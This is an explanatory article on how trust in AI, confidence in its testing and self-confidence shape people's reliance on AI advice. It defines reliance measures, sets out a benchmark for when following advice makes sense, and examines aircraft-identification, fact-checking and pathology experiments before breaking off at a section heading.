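# How trust in AI and confidence in its testing affect reliance on AI advice

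## Trust, confidence in testing and reliance: what they mean and how they are measured

Reliance on AI advice means acting on a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system when a person makes the final decision. Psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study it because people both accept recommendations they should have rejected and reject others that would have helped. Few users can check for themselves how good a system is, so they decide whether to follow its advice using other things, such as their opinion of AI in general, a statement that somebody has tested the system, the mistakes they have seen it make, or their view of their own skill.

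*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries decisions roughly like this one. A woman has ten seconds to look at a picture of a partly hidden military aircraft and say whether it belongs to her own country or to an adversary. She answers "friendly", but an AI system then labels the aircraft "enemy". All she knows about the system, in the study's wording, is that it "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". She can then keep or change her answer.

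Her *baseline trust* is how favourably she regarded AI in general before she heard of this system. Her *confidence in testing* is her belief that people or procedures she does not check herself have adequately tested and evaluated this particular system for the task. The sentence about extensive testing gives no figure, so she has to guess how often the system identifies aircraft correctly, and that guess is its *perceived accuracy*. Her *self-confidence* is how good she believes she is at telling aircraft apart without help. If she changes her answer to "enemy", she shows *reliance*. Reliance is the only one of the five that an observer can record directly, because it is a behaviour rather than a belief or attitude.

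Trust in AI, confidence in its testing and reliance on its advice can easily diverge. A person may dislike AI and still assume that an air force tests its equipment. She may believe that the testers did their job properly and found the system mediocre. She may expect the system to be right nine times in ten and still keep her own answer, because she expects to be right nineteen times in twenty. Or she may switch to the system's answer with no opinion of the system at all, because the picture was too blurry for her to judge.

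The experiment's wording also mixes training with testing. A respondent could reasonably take "extensive training" to mean that the system is better, rather than that somebody has checked it more carefully.

The screen could have shown other information. A message such as "correct on 92% of test images" would be a *stated accuracy*, a figure that the user gets from someone else and that usually comes from a test. If she had worked with the system for a week and seen it get 17 of 20 aircraft right, its *observed accuracy* would be 85%. Her own belief about its accuracy could differ from both figures. A figure attached to this one aircraft ("enemy, 71%") would be a *confidence score*, which is the probability that the system assigns to a single recommendation, not a measure of her own confidence. A *certification label* would show that the system had passed an audit or met a standard, and it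 could raise her confidence in testing without giving her any figure.

### Trust as a choice, confidence as an expectation

The idea that trust and confidence are different attitudes comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, a reissue of a 1988 essay, describes both as expectations that may be disappointed. People who have confidence do not consider alternatives. They leave home in the morning without a weapon, for example, and go for a walk without thinking that a car may suddenly leave the road. When their confidence is disappointed, they blame something outside themselves. Trust involves a choice, such as whether to buy a used car or hire a babysitter, and people who choose badly regret their choice.

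Luhmann adds that trust only comes into play when the possible damage may exceed the advantage sought, because otherwise the decision is an ordinary calculation. He distinguishes trust from confidence by whether people see the disappointment as depending on their own earlier behaviour, not by probability. The same visit to a doctor can therefore be an act of trust for a patient who sees it as a risky choice, and a case of confidence in the medical system for one who sees no alternative.

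Horowitz and Kahn apply the distinction between trust and confidence to AI. They define trust as an active decision to believe in a specific actor, often based on knowledge or shared experience. Confidence rests on laws, social norms and established benchmarks, and does not require a choice. Confidence in an algorithm is faith in the people who programmed it, the testers who determined whether it is reliable, and the evaluation processes around its design and use. Users who do not understand a system can also gain confidence from outside data on its reliability. Confidence in testing is the part of confidence that concerns testers and evaluation.

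The link between trust and familiarity is more their idea than Luhmann's. He treats familiarity as the background against which people form both trust and confidence. So people who have used AI a lot may differ from newcomers both in their opinion of AI and in how they interpret the words "extensive testing".

Applied strictly, Luhmann's criterion separates confidence from trust in the aircraft decision. The woman did not choose the testers and cannot inspect their work, so she can only have confidence in them or lack it. But she is free to refuse the recommendation, so switching is an act of trust, because she can regret her own choice if the aircraft turns out to be friendly.

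Horowitz and Kahn's experiment measures "trust in AI" more loosely, as a score built from agreement with seven statements, including that AI is exciting, that it is sinister, and that it is on balance more accurate than humans. Respondents risk nothing by answering, and the score reflects a general attitude, so "baseline trust" is the better name for it. Horowitz and Kahn set confidence in the system by varying its description, and did not measure it with similar questions. They inferred self-confidence from the number of aircraft a respondent identified correctly in five practice rounds. This measures skill, though the feedback in those rounds gave respondents a chance to notice how well they were doing.

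### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Engineers came to the same vocabulary through work on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of research on people and machines, defines trust as a person's attitude that someone or something else will help them reach their goals when they are vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. It places trust in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow.

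Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a device but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence can also affect reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425, or about 18% of the variation), so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

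Lee and See's central idea is *calibration*, the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. They call trust that exceeds this capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

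Lee and See add two finer standards to calibration. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. A user who feels much the same about a system that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust varies by function and moment or applies to the system as a whole. Suppose that the aircraft system is right 90% of the time in clear sky and 60% in cloud, and that half the aircraft appear in cloud. A user who expects 75% throughout is right about the average but expects too little of the system in clear sky and too much in cloud. A general assurance that the system has been tested does not correct these errors.

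Lee and See's diagram of calibration plots trust against the automation's capability, which they also label trustworthiness. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, distinguish trust, the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. Policy documents such as the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI set conditions on the system, while user studies examine when people trust it. Trust and trustworthiness can each change without the other. For example, a reassuring label can raise trust without changing the system. A test doesn't improve the system either, unless somebody fixes the problems it uncovers, but an honest report of the result gives users a reason to trust the system more or less than before.

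Lee and See also describe a way of forming trust that is similar to Luhmann's confidence, in which people trust engineers because of the profession's education and regulation rather than any one engineer's ability. They report that studies of trust between people found no reliable relation between general trust and trust in a specific partner, which is a reason to measure baseline trust separately from attitudes to a particular system.

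### Measuring reliance

Most experiments have the person answer, see the advice, then answer again. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether the advice changed the person's mind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the format to earlier research on human advice, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used this format.

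The simplest measure of reliance is the *switching rate*, the share of decisions in which a person changes their first answer after receiving advice. Studies differ in which decisions they count. Horowitz and Kahn count every round with advice, even when the advice matched the first answer, whereas *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) counts only rounds in which the two initially differed. If a person receives advice 100 times, disagrees with it 40 times and switches in 20 of those cases, her switching rate is 20% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

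Some studies instead report agreement, the share of final answers that match the system's. Agreement is a weaker sign of reliance because it also counts matching answers that the person would have given without the advice.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*, the distance moved toward the advice divided by the distance available:

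weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between them. If she first estimates that an aircraft is 200 kilometres away, the system estimates 300, and she settles on 240, she has moved 40 of a possible 100 kilometres, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice. It also does not account for the aircraft's true distance, so it does not show whether she should have moved further, as she should have if the aircraft was 320 kilometres away, or not at all, if it was 180.

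### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

To judge the decision as well as describe it, one has to know whether the advice was right. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

*Appropriate reliance*, as a pattern over many decisions, means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The switching rate cannot measure this, because it counts good and bad switches together. For example, two people might each disagree with the system about 100 aircraft. Each aircraft has only two possible answers, so either the person or the system is right each time, and the system is right in 60 cases. Both people switch to the system's answer 60 times, so they have the same switching rate.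 The first switches in 54 of the cases where the system is right and 6 where it is wrong, and ends with 88 correct answers. The second switches in 30 cases of each kind and ends with 40 correct answers, the same score as someone who ignored the system entirely.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring the two halves separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person whose first answer was wrong switches to the AI's answer when it is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person whose first answer was right keeps it when the AI's advice is wrong. The better of the two imaginary judges scores 90% on the first measure and 85% on the second, and the worse one scores 50% and 25%. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also combines the measures in a ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate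 of following wrong advice. The better judge's ratio is 6 and the worse judge's is about 0.67. A ratio below 1 means the person is more likely to follow wrong advice than right advice.

These measures leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. The simpler scheme in the table includes them because it uses only the advice and the final answer. It therefore counts a person as over-reliant if they started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing advice that gave the same answer, even though the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach and two using a third, so "over-reliance" may not be the same quantity from one article to the next.

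Even a score for appropriate reliance can mislead if it combines cases of right and wrong advice. When the system is right more often than not, such a score can rise just because people follow more of its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often they followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

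All of this assumes there is a correct answer. For numerical estimates, researchers can still check whether the advice was closer to the truth than the person's own figure, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* credits people for moving to a less wrong number. For personal and moral advice, the subject of *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), there may be no single correct answer.

*Automation bias* is a pattern of relying on automated advice more than its quality warrants, and experiments measure it mostly as following wrong advice. *Algorithm aversion* is a pattern of rejecting algorithmic advice that deserved to be followed. Horowitz and Kahn describe the groups that switched most as those most prone to automation bias, but their main outcome, the switching rate, does not separate right advice from wrong, though a figure in their appendix does. Following one wrong recommendation does not prove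 a bias either. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and its mistakes look just like its successes, a person who always follows it will follow wrong advice five times in 100, but may still have no better policy available.

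## When following advice makes sense: the system's accuracy against one's own

A person who always follows a system's advice will be right as often as the system is, so someone who cannot tell its good advice from its bad should follow it only when the system is more accurate than they are. This comparison gives a benchmark for judging how people respond to advice and for working out how much a test result should influence them.

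### The rule for two possible answers

Suppose again that a user must decide whether an aircraft is friendly or enemy, and that the two kinds are equally common. The user identifies an aircraft correctly with probability *s* and the system with probability *a*, whichever kind it is. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is equally likely to be wrong whether the user is right or wrong.

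When the two disagree, one of them must be right. The system is right and the user wrong with probability a(1 − s), and the reverse happens with probability s(1 − a). So, given a disagreement:

probability that the system is right = a(1 − s) ÷ [a(1 − s) + s(1 − a)]

This is above one half only if a(1 − s) is greater than s(1 − a), which simplifies to a > s.

Suppose the system is right 70% of the time. The example below compares two users over 100 aircraft, one barely more accurate than a coin toss and the other more accurate than the system.

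| User's own accuracy | Disagreements | System right | User right | Chance that the system is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 49 | 33 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 77% | 39 | 16 | 23 | 0.41 |

The weaker user should switch to the system's answer whenever they disagree, and the stronger user should keep her own. The system is equally accurate in both rows, but a disagreement with the stronger user is better evidence that the system is wrong.

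The stronger user gains nothing from the system if she goes only by these averages, but she can gain if she knows which pictures are hard for her. Suppose she gets 95% right on the half of the pictures that are clear and only 59% right on the half that are blurry, which still averages 77%. If she keeps her own answers on the clear pictures and follows the system on the blurry ones, she will be right 82.5% of the time, which is better than either of them alone. She should therefore compare the system's accuracy with her own accuracy on pictures like the one in front of her.

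The rule also changes if the two answers are not equally likely. If only a quarter of aircraft are hostile, and the weaker user calls an aircraft "friendly" but the system labels it "enemy", the chance that the system is right falls from 0.67 to 0.41. The rule also depends on which error is worse. Someone who would much rather miss an enemy than fire on a friend should switch to "enemy" only if the chance that it is correct is better than even.

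The user and the system often make correlated errors, for example because the same cloud hides the aircraft from both. If *b* is the probability that both are right, the system alone is right with probability a − b and the user alone with probability s − b. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right becomes (a − b) ÷ (a + s − 2b). This is still above one half only when a > s, so the rule holds even when errors are correlated.

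But correlated errors make disagreements rarer and more informative. With independent errors, the weaker user and the system are both right about 37 aircraft in 100. If they were both right about 45, they would disagree about only 33, and the system would be right in 25 of those, or 76%. Following the system would still gain her 17 correct answers. Agreement would reassure her less, because a shared answer would be right 67% of the time, compared with 72% with independent errors.

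People's own estimates can become more correlated with an AI's as they use it. The Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, a summary of six longitudinal studies of corporate credit rating, reports that people's first estimates became more similar to the AI's suggestions over three sessions, and that overall accuracy improved. Such users have a better *s* after using the AI, but they have less reason to treat its agreement as a second opinion.

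### What a test result should change

The user doesn't know *a*, so she relies on her estimate of it, the perceived accuracy. How much a test result should change that estimate depends on how firmly she held it. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of earlier successes and failures. Someone with a Beta(6, 4) belief expects the system to be right 60% of the time, about as firmly as if she had seen it get six cases right and four wrong. Someone with a Beta(60, 40) belief also expects 60%, but about as firmly as if she had seen 100 cases.

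Both now learn that the system got 90 out of 100 test cases right. To update, they add the test's counts to their own:

weak belief: (6 + 90) ÷ (10 + 100) = 0.87

strong belief: (60 + 90) ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.75

They started from the same expectation, read the same result and ended 12 percentage points apart, and neither made a mistake. So two people can react differently to a test report without either being biased.

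The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the present one. Suppose the person with the weak belief suspects that the testers used only clear photographs, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the result applies to what she is looking at. She expects an accuracy of 0.87 if it applies and returns to her earlier estimate of 0.60 if it does not, so her perceived accuracy should be the average of the two, about 0.74. In this simple model, her confidence in testing is the weight she gives to the test result.

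That weight can decide whether she should follow the advice. Suppose her own accuracy is 77%. If she fully accepts the test, she expects the system to be 87% accurate and should switch to its answer. If she gives the test even odds of applying, she expects 74% and should keep her own answer. She would need to think it about 62% likely that the test applies before switching made sense. If her own accuracy were 53%, she should follow the system even if she thought the test worthless, because she would still expect 60% accuracy from it. If her own accuracy were 90%, she should keep her answer even if she fully accepted the test.

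Confidence in testing should therefore change the decision only for users whose own accuracy is between 60% and 87%. If few users are in that range, a statement about testing could have a small average effect even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

All of this is a benchmark rather than a finding about people. Few users could write down their beliefs as two counts, and many have only a vague idea of their own accuracy.

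### Self-confidence and under-response

In 1992, long before AI advice was common, John Lee and Neville Moray identified a trade-off between trust in automation and self-confidence. As Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people who trust the automation more than their own judgement are more likely to follow its output. This resembles the rule a > s, except that people compare their beliefs about the machine with their beliefs about themselves, and either can be wrong.

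Later work on AI supports the idea that people make such a comparison. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2021) gave more than 1,100 online workers suggestions from an AI or equivalent suggestions from a group of their peers. Participants' beliefs about how well humans and AI perform at the task affected whether they heeded the advice. When they did heed it, they used AI and peer advice in much the same way. The researchers propose a two-stage model in which people first decide whether to use the advice and then how much to use it.

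People who follow good advice too rarely may be underrating the system or overrating themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to separate these errors in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true, and they could search the web before answering. The researchers calibrated the probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true. They explained this to participants, checked their understanding, and paid them for correct answers.

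Participants got 73.5% of statements right, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI on statements it rated at 50%, getting 62% of those right, but worse than if they had followed it when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

That second pattern could come from thinking too little of the AI or too much of oneself. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers ran another experiment in which participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and some without it. They used the unaided answers to estimate how informative participants' own evidence was, then compared how participants combined that evidence with the AI's probability to how an ideal reasoner would.

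One version of the comparison uses log-odds, a scale on which an ideal reasoner adds up independent pieces of evidence, each with a weight of 1. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false before any evidence, a participant's own evidence makes it 70% likely to be true, and the AI's estimate is 25%. An ideal reasoner would arrive at about 44% and answer "false", while someone using the participants' weights would arrive at about 62% and answer "true".

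According to Agarwal and colleagues, correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, and correcting the neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. They did not pre-register this part of the analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. It allows for overlap between people's own evidence and the AI's, though the overlap was small, with a correlation between human and AI assessments of 0.200 for false statements and 0.133 for true ones.

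Earlier work by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite among professional radiologists, who gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.87. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two studies also used different tasks, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

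Publishing test results can improve decisions by correcting users' views of the system. A better report would have helped the fact-checkers very little, because their view was already nearly right, but it might have helped the radiologists much more.

As AI systems improve, people lose more accuracy by giving too little weight to AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and used the behaviour of their 2024 participants to predict how accurate people would be. With web search, Sol alone gets 86.4% of statements right, while people who saw its probabilities would get 83.0%. On the same sample, people who saw GPT-4o's probabilities would score slightly higher than the model alone, at 74.1% against 73.3%. The prediction assumes that people would react to a given probability as they did in 2024. The answer key is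 also imperfect, as 12 of the 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers checked came from a wrong or ambiguous label.

### How self-confidence goes wrong

A game experiment is a starker example of people overriding advice that was at least as good as their own judgement. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played the Diner's Dilemma, in which three diners split the bill and each repeatedly chooses between a cheap dish and an expensive one. An automated adviser recommended a dish, and the researchers varied how often it erred. Players made the best choice 59% of the time. In simulations, the adviser made the best choice 78% of the time without errors and 60% in its most error-prone version, so the average player would have chosen at least as well by following any version of it.

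Players who claimed more familiarity with this kind of game scored lower on a test of the rules. They also followed the adviser less, although they reported trusting it more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players may have thought the adviser was good but that they were better, or that some may have overstated their trust because they knew researchers were evaluating them. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because claimed familiarity is only an indirect measure of self-confidence.

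Even years of feedback may not teach people how accurate they are. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence persists despite years of accurate, precise, public, and continuous feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated chess players with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. Chess ratings measure playing strength with unusual precision, yet the players remained overconfident. Most people who receive AI advice have no similarly precise measure of their own accuracy at the task.

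Self-confidence can also be too low. Chong and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied how these two kinds of confidence affect whether people accept AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue from these results that self-confidence was the main factor in every group, and that low self-confidence made people more willing to rely on AI while high self-confidence led some to reject it unfairly. For their own aircraft task, Horowitz and Kahn used practice scores as a proxy for self-confidence and hypothesized that more confident people would be harder to sway.

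Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for failures and kept relying on an AI that performed badly. Such self-blame can distort the benchmark comparison and reinforce itself. Suppose a user who is right 77% of the time works with a system that is right 70% of the time. After wrong advice leads to a run of bad joint decisions, she should think less of the system. If she instead decides that she is right only 65% of the time, she will follow the system more, and its next mistakes will give her more reason to doubt herself.

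Beginners may be especially prone to defer. The participants in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) were novices at the task. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they became less confident in their final one, but their confidence fell less if they switched to the AI's answer than if they kept their own. The researchers suggest that novices may trust outside advice more than themselves, which is reasonable if the adviser is better at the task.

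An AI system may affect how confident users are in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence scores that a system displays. If it does while their accuracy stays the same, a user who had judged her own ability well may start to overestimate or underestimate it. She would then be comparing the system's accuracy with an estimate of her own that the system had influenced.

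It is less certain how far self-confidence causes reliance rather than just correlating with it. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people's self-confidence significantly influenced their acceptance of recommendations regardless of the AI's stated accuracy. The paper estimates that perfect control over self-confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI by 47.6% through less under-reliance and by 51.6% through less over-reliance. It also describes such control as unrealistic, so these figures are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

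Reliance can also change without a change in self-confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared ordinary advice with advice from a system that sometimes abstained, giving no recommendation. Abstention changed how readily experts accepted the advice they did get, but there was no evidence that it changed how sure participants were of their own answers beforehand, so a shift in self-confidence is an unlikely explanation for the effect. Although the instructions had described selective advice favourably, experts in the two groups accepted advice at statistically indistinguishable rates until they had seen the system abstain.

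### Experience and time pressure in pathology

Numerical estimates need a different benchmark, because people can average their own figure with the system's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the best weight of advice is the user's average squared error divided by the sum of the user's and the system's average squared errors. If both are equally accurate, the weight should be 0.5. If the system's typical error is twice the user's, its advice should still get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. In the two-answer task, by contrast, a user should give a less accurate system no weight unless she can pick out the cases where it is better. Rosbach and colleagues cite 0.5 as a standard for rational use of independent advice, and about 0.3 as the weight people usually give it.

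Their own study tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detector that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

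The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. Reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. It was 0.06 lower for each step up through four bands of experience, so the most experienced group relied on the AI about 0.18 less than the least experienced. Reliance was also 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, though this was only borderline significant (p = 0.050). It was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the final estimate.

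These associations fit the idea that more confident people take less advice, but they cannot establish it, because the measure counts any change between the two rounds as reliance, even a change away from the AI's prediction. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw the AI predict 40% and then answered 10% would score 0.25. Experienced pathologists might score lower simply because they give more consistent estimates when they see the same image twice.

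Participants seemed to distinguish good advice from bad to some degree. In a regression model of their final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap could arise even if participants did not judge the AI's advice at all, because a second look at an image would tend to correct an unusually poor first estimate and so bring it closer to the AI's better prediction.

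With the AI's help, participants' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, since that is the minimum proportion of tumour cells for one form of DNA sequencing. The smaller average error did not guarantee better decisions at this threshold. Participants switched from a correct assessment to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 cases (7%), and from a wrong assessment to the AI's correct one in 29.

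The extra reliance under time pressure may have been justified, because the countdown made people's unaided estimates worse and had no effect on the AI, so the best weight to put on its predictions went up. The countdown may also have made wrong advice more harmful. Participants gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one in 19 cases with a countdown and 19 without. Their final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

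## Two experiments that varied how well tested the adviser was said to be

Horowitz and Kahn ran their aircraft experiment in 2022 and published it in 2024. They randomly varied the sentence about testing from one picture to the next, so the results show how much such a sentence affects people's reliance on advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and reported the results in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). The cadets responded to the sentence more strongly than young civilians had.

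### An adviser that was right half the time

About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The task resembles a real one, and Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification helped cause three deaths.

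Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and nothing hidden, and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten rounds of the real task. In the first five, they had ten seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. In the last five, they had seven seconds, and one of the three features was completely hidden.

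After each first answer, participants were randomly assigned to a condition for that round. In one round in nine, they learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. In the other eight, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was an AI algorithm in half of these rounds and a human analyst in the other half. It was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as "still undergoing testing and being trained".

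The AI's recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong under either description. The task had two possible answers, so a participant who always followed the AI described as extensively tested would have done no better than someone tossing a coin. Participants had little chance to notice this because only the practice rounds gave feedback. Since the description was unrelated to accuracy, the experiment can show whether a statement about testing changes reliance, but not whether it makes reliance more appropriate.

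### How much the description mattered

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the 80,158 rounds with advice. In a linear model of the AI rounds, they changed it 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing (standard error 0.4). For human analysts, the difference was 1.6 points. Participants changed their answer 3.5 points more often in the harder AI rounds, about twice the difference linked to testing, but the harder rounds always came last, so fatigue may have contributed.

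The 23% switching rate includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so it understates how often participants switched when the adviser contradicted them. Advice that is right at random half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, however skilled the participant. If every switch followed a contradiction, participants switched in about 46% of disagreements, and the description changed that rate from roughly 44% to 48%. The true rate is probably a little lower, because some people change an answer that the adviser has just confirmed.

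Every round that offered advice also described the adviser's testing, so the 1.7 points measure only the difference between the two descriptions. Being told that testing was extensive may have made people more willing to switch, or being told that it was unfinished may have put them off.

The description also mixes testing with training, so its effect could come from confidence in testing, from perceived accuracy or from both. Horowitz and Kahn did not ask participants how well they thought the adviser had been tested, or how often they expected it to be right. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary testing and training independently and ask about each belief.

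The description also changed from round to round, so the AI could be described as extensively tested for one picture and still in testing for the next. These changes may have drawn attention to the wording or made it harder to take seriously. People who work with a single system and read one description of it could respond more or less strongly.

The benchmark implies that a small average effect does not mean people disregard testing. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, which is barely better than guessing. Anyone who expected even the unfinished system to beat 53% should therefore have followed both systems' advice. By that standard, the surprising result is that participants kept their own answer in more than half of the disagreements.

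Horowitz and Kahn also found that people switched most often for an extensively tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold humans and AI to different standards, and may prefer even a half-trained algorithm to an analyst prone to human error. The reversal must be slight, because a large one would have made the description matter noticeably more for human advisers than for AI, and its effect was almost the same for both.

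Another of their figures makes AI advice look more persuasive than it was. In a model of all 90,160 rounds, AI advice has an effect of 4.5 points. But the model compares AI advice with an average that is lowered by rounds without any advice, in which nobody could switch. By a rough calculation, the model would show an effect of about 4 points even if people had switched equally often for AI and human advisers.

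### Baseline trust

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with more baseline trust to follow AI advice more often. People with the lowest trust scores switched least, but among everyone else, switching did not rise steadily with trust.

The description's effect also seemed to depend on trust. Among participants below the median trust score, it made less difference whether the AI was described as having finished its testing. Participants above the median were substantially more likely to switch when it was. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people must overcome a barrier of distrust before testing and expected accuracy become more important. If the description had no effect on the less trusting half, an effect of about 3.4 points in the other half would produce an average of 1.7.

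Their evidence for this is a graph of average switching at each level of trust. They do not report a statistical test of whether the description's effect differed between the two halves, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern is chance. The pattern could also arise without a barrier. Sceptics may have held firmer expectations, which the updating model says should change less in response to the same news about testing.

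The trust scores have weaknesses too. According to Kahn and colleagues, participants in both experiments answered the questions about AI after the ten rounds, so "baseline" trust may partly reflect what they thought of the advice they had just received. About 18% of the rounds came from people with no trust score, perhaps because they answered "don't know" to some questions.

Horowitz and Kahn's June 2023 preprint includes a score for "AI sentiment" in four models of switching on AI advice, but does not state whether a high score means a favourable or unfavourable view of AI. The score's coefficients therefore cannot count for or against an effect of trust. They are negative in all four models, but only one is distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level (−0.349, standard error 0.158). If a high score means a favourable view, people with more baseline trust switched slightly less often,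 after allowing for their AI background and other differences. If it means an unfavourable view, the result supports the original hypothesis. Evidence from other tasks is clearer. In *Bias in the Loop*, for example, participants who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions.

### Practice scores and self-confidence

Participants who did well in practice switched their answers less often. Those who got none of the five practice pictures right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who got all five right. The description of the AI's testing made little difference to low scorers, but perfect scorers switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as extensively tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. The exception was advice from human analysts described as extensively tested, which participants switched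 to about 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

If the practice score is a reasonable proxy for self-confidence, people who think they are good at the task rely less on the adviser and want evidence of testing before they accept advice. This pattern is consistent with the benchmark.

But five pictures are too few to measure anyone's skill well. If every participant's chance of getting each picture right had been 53%, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of 1.12 pictures. The actual standard deviation was 1.21, so most of the variation was probably due to luck. Someone with a perfect score might well have been right only about 60% of the time in a longer practice session.

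If high scorers were mostly lucky, the encouraging feedback explains why they switched less better than their skill does, which supports the interpretation in terms of self-confidence. Asking them how confident they were would have given better evidence. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people's stated confidence predicted changes of mind almost three times as strongly as whether their first answer was right did.

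Attention is another possible explanation. People who studied the practice pictures carefully may also have read the description carefully. People who clicked through the survey would rarely get a perfect score and would respond to both descriptions the same way. That would produce a larger effect among high scorers even if nobody's self-confidence had changed.

### Knowing a little about AI

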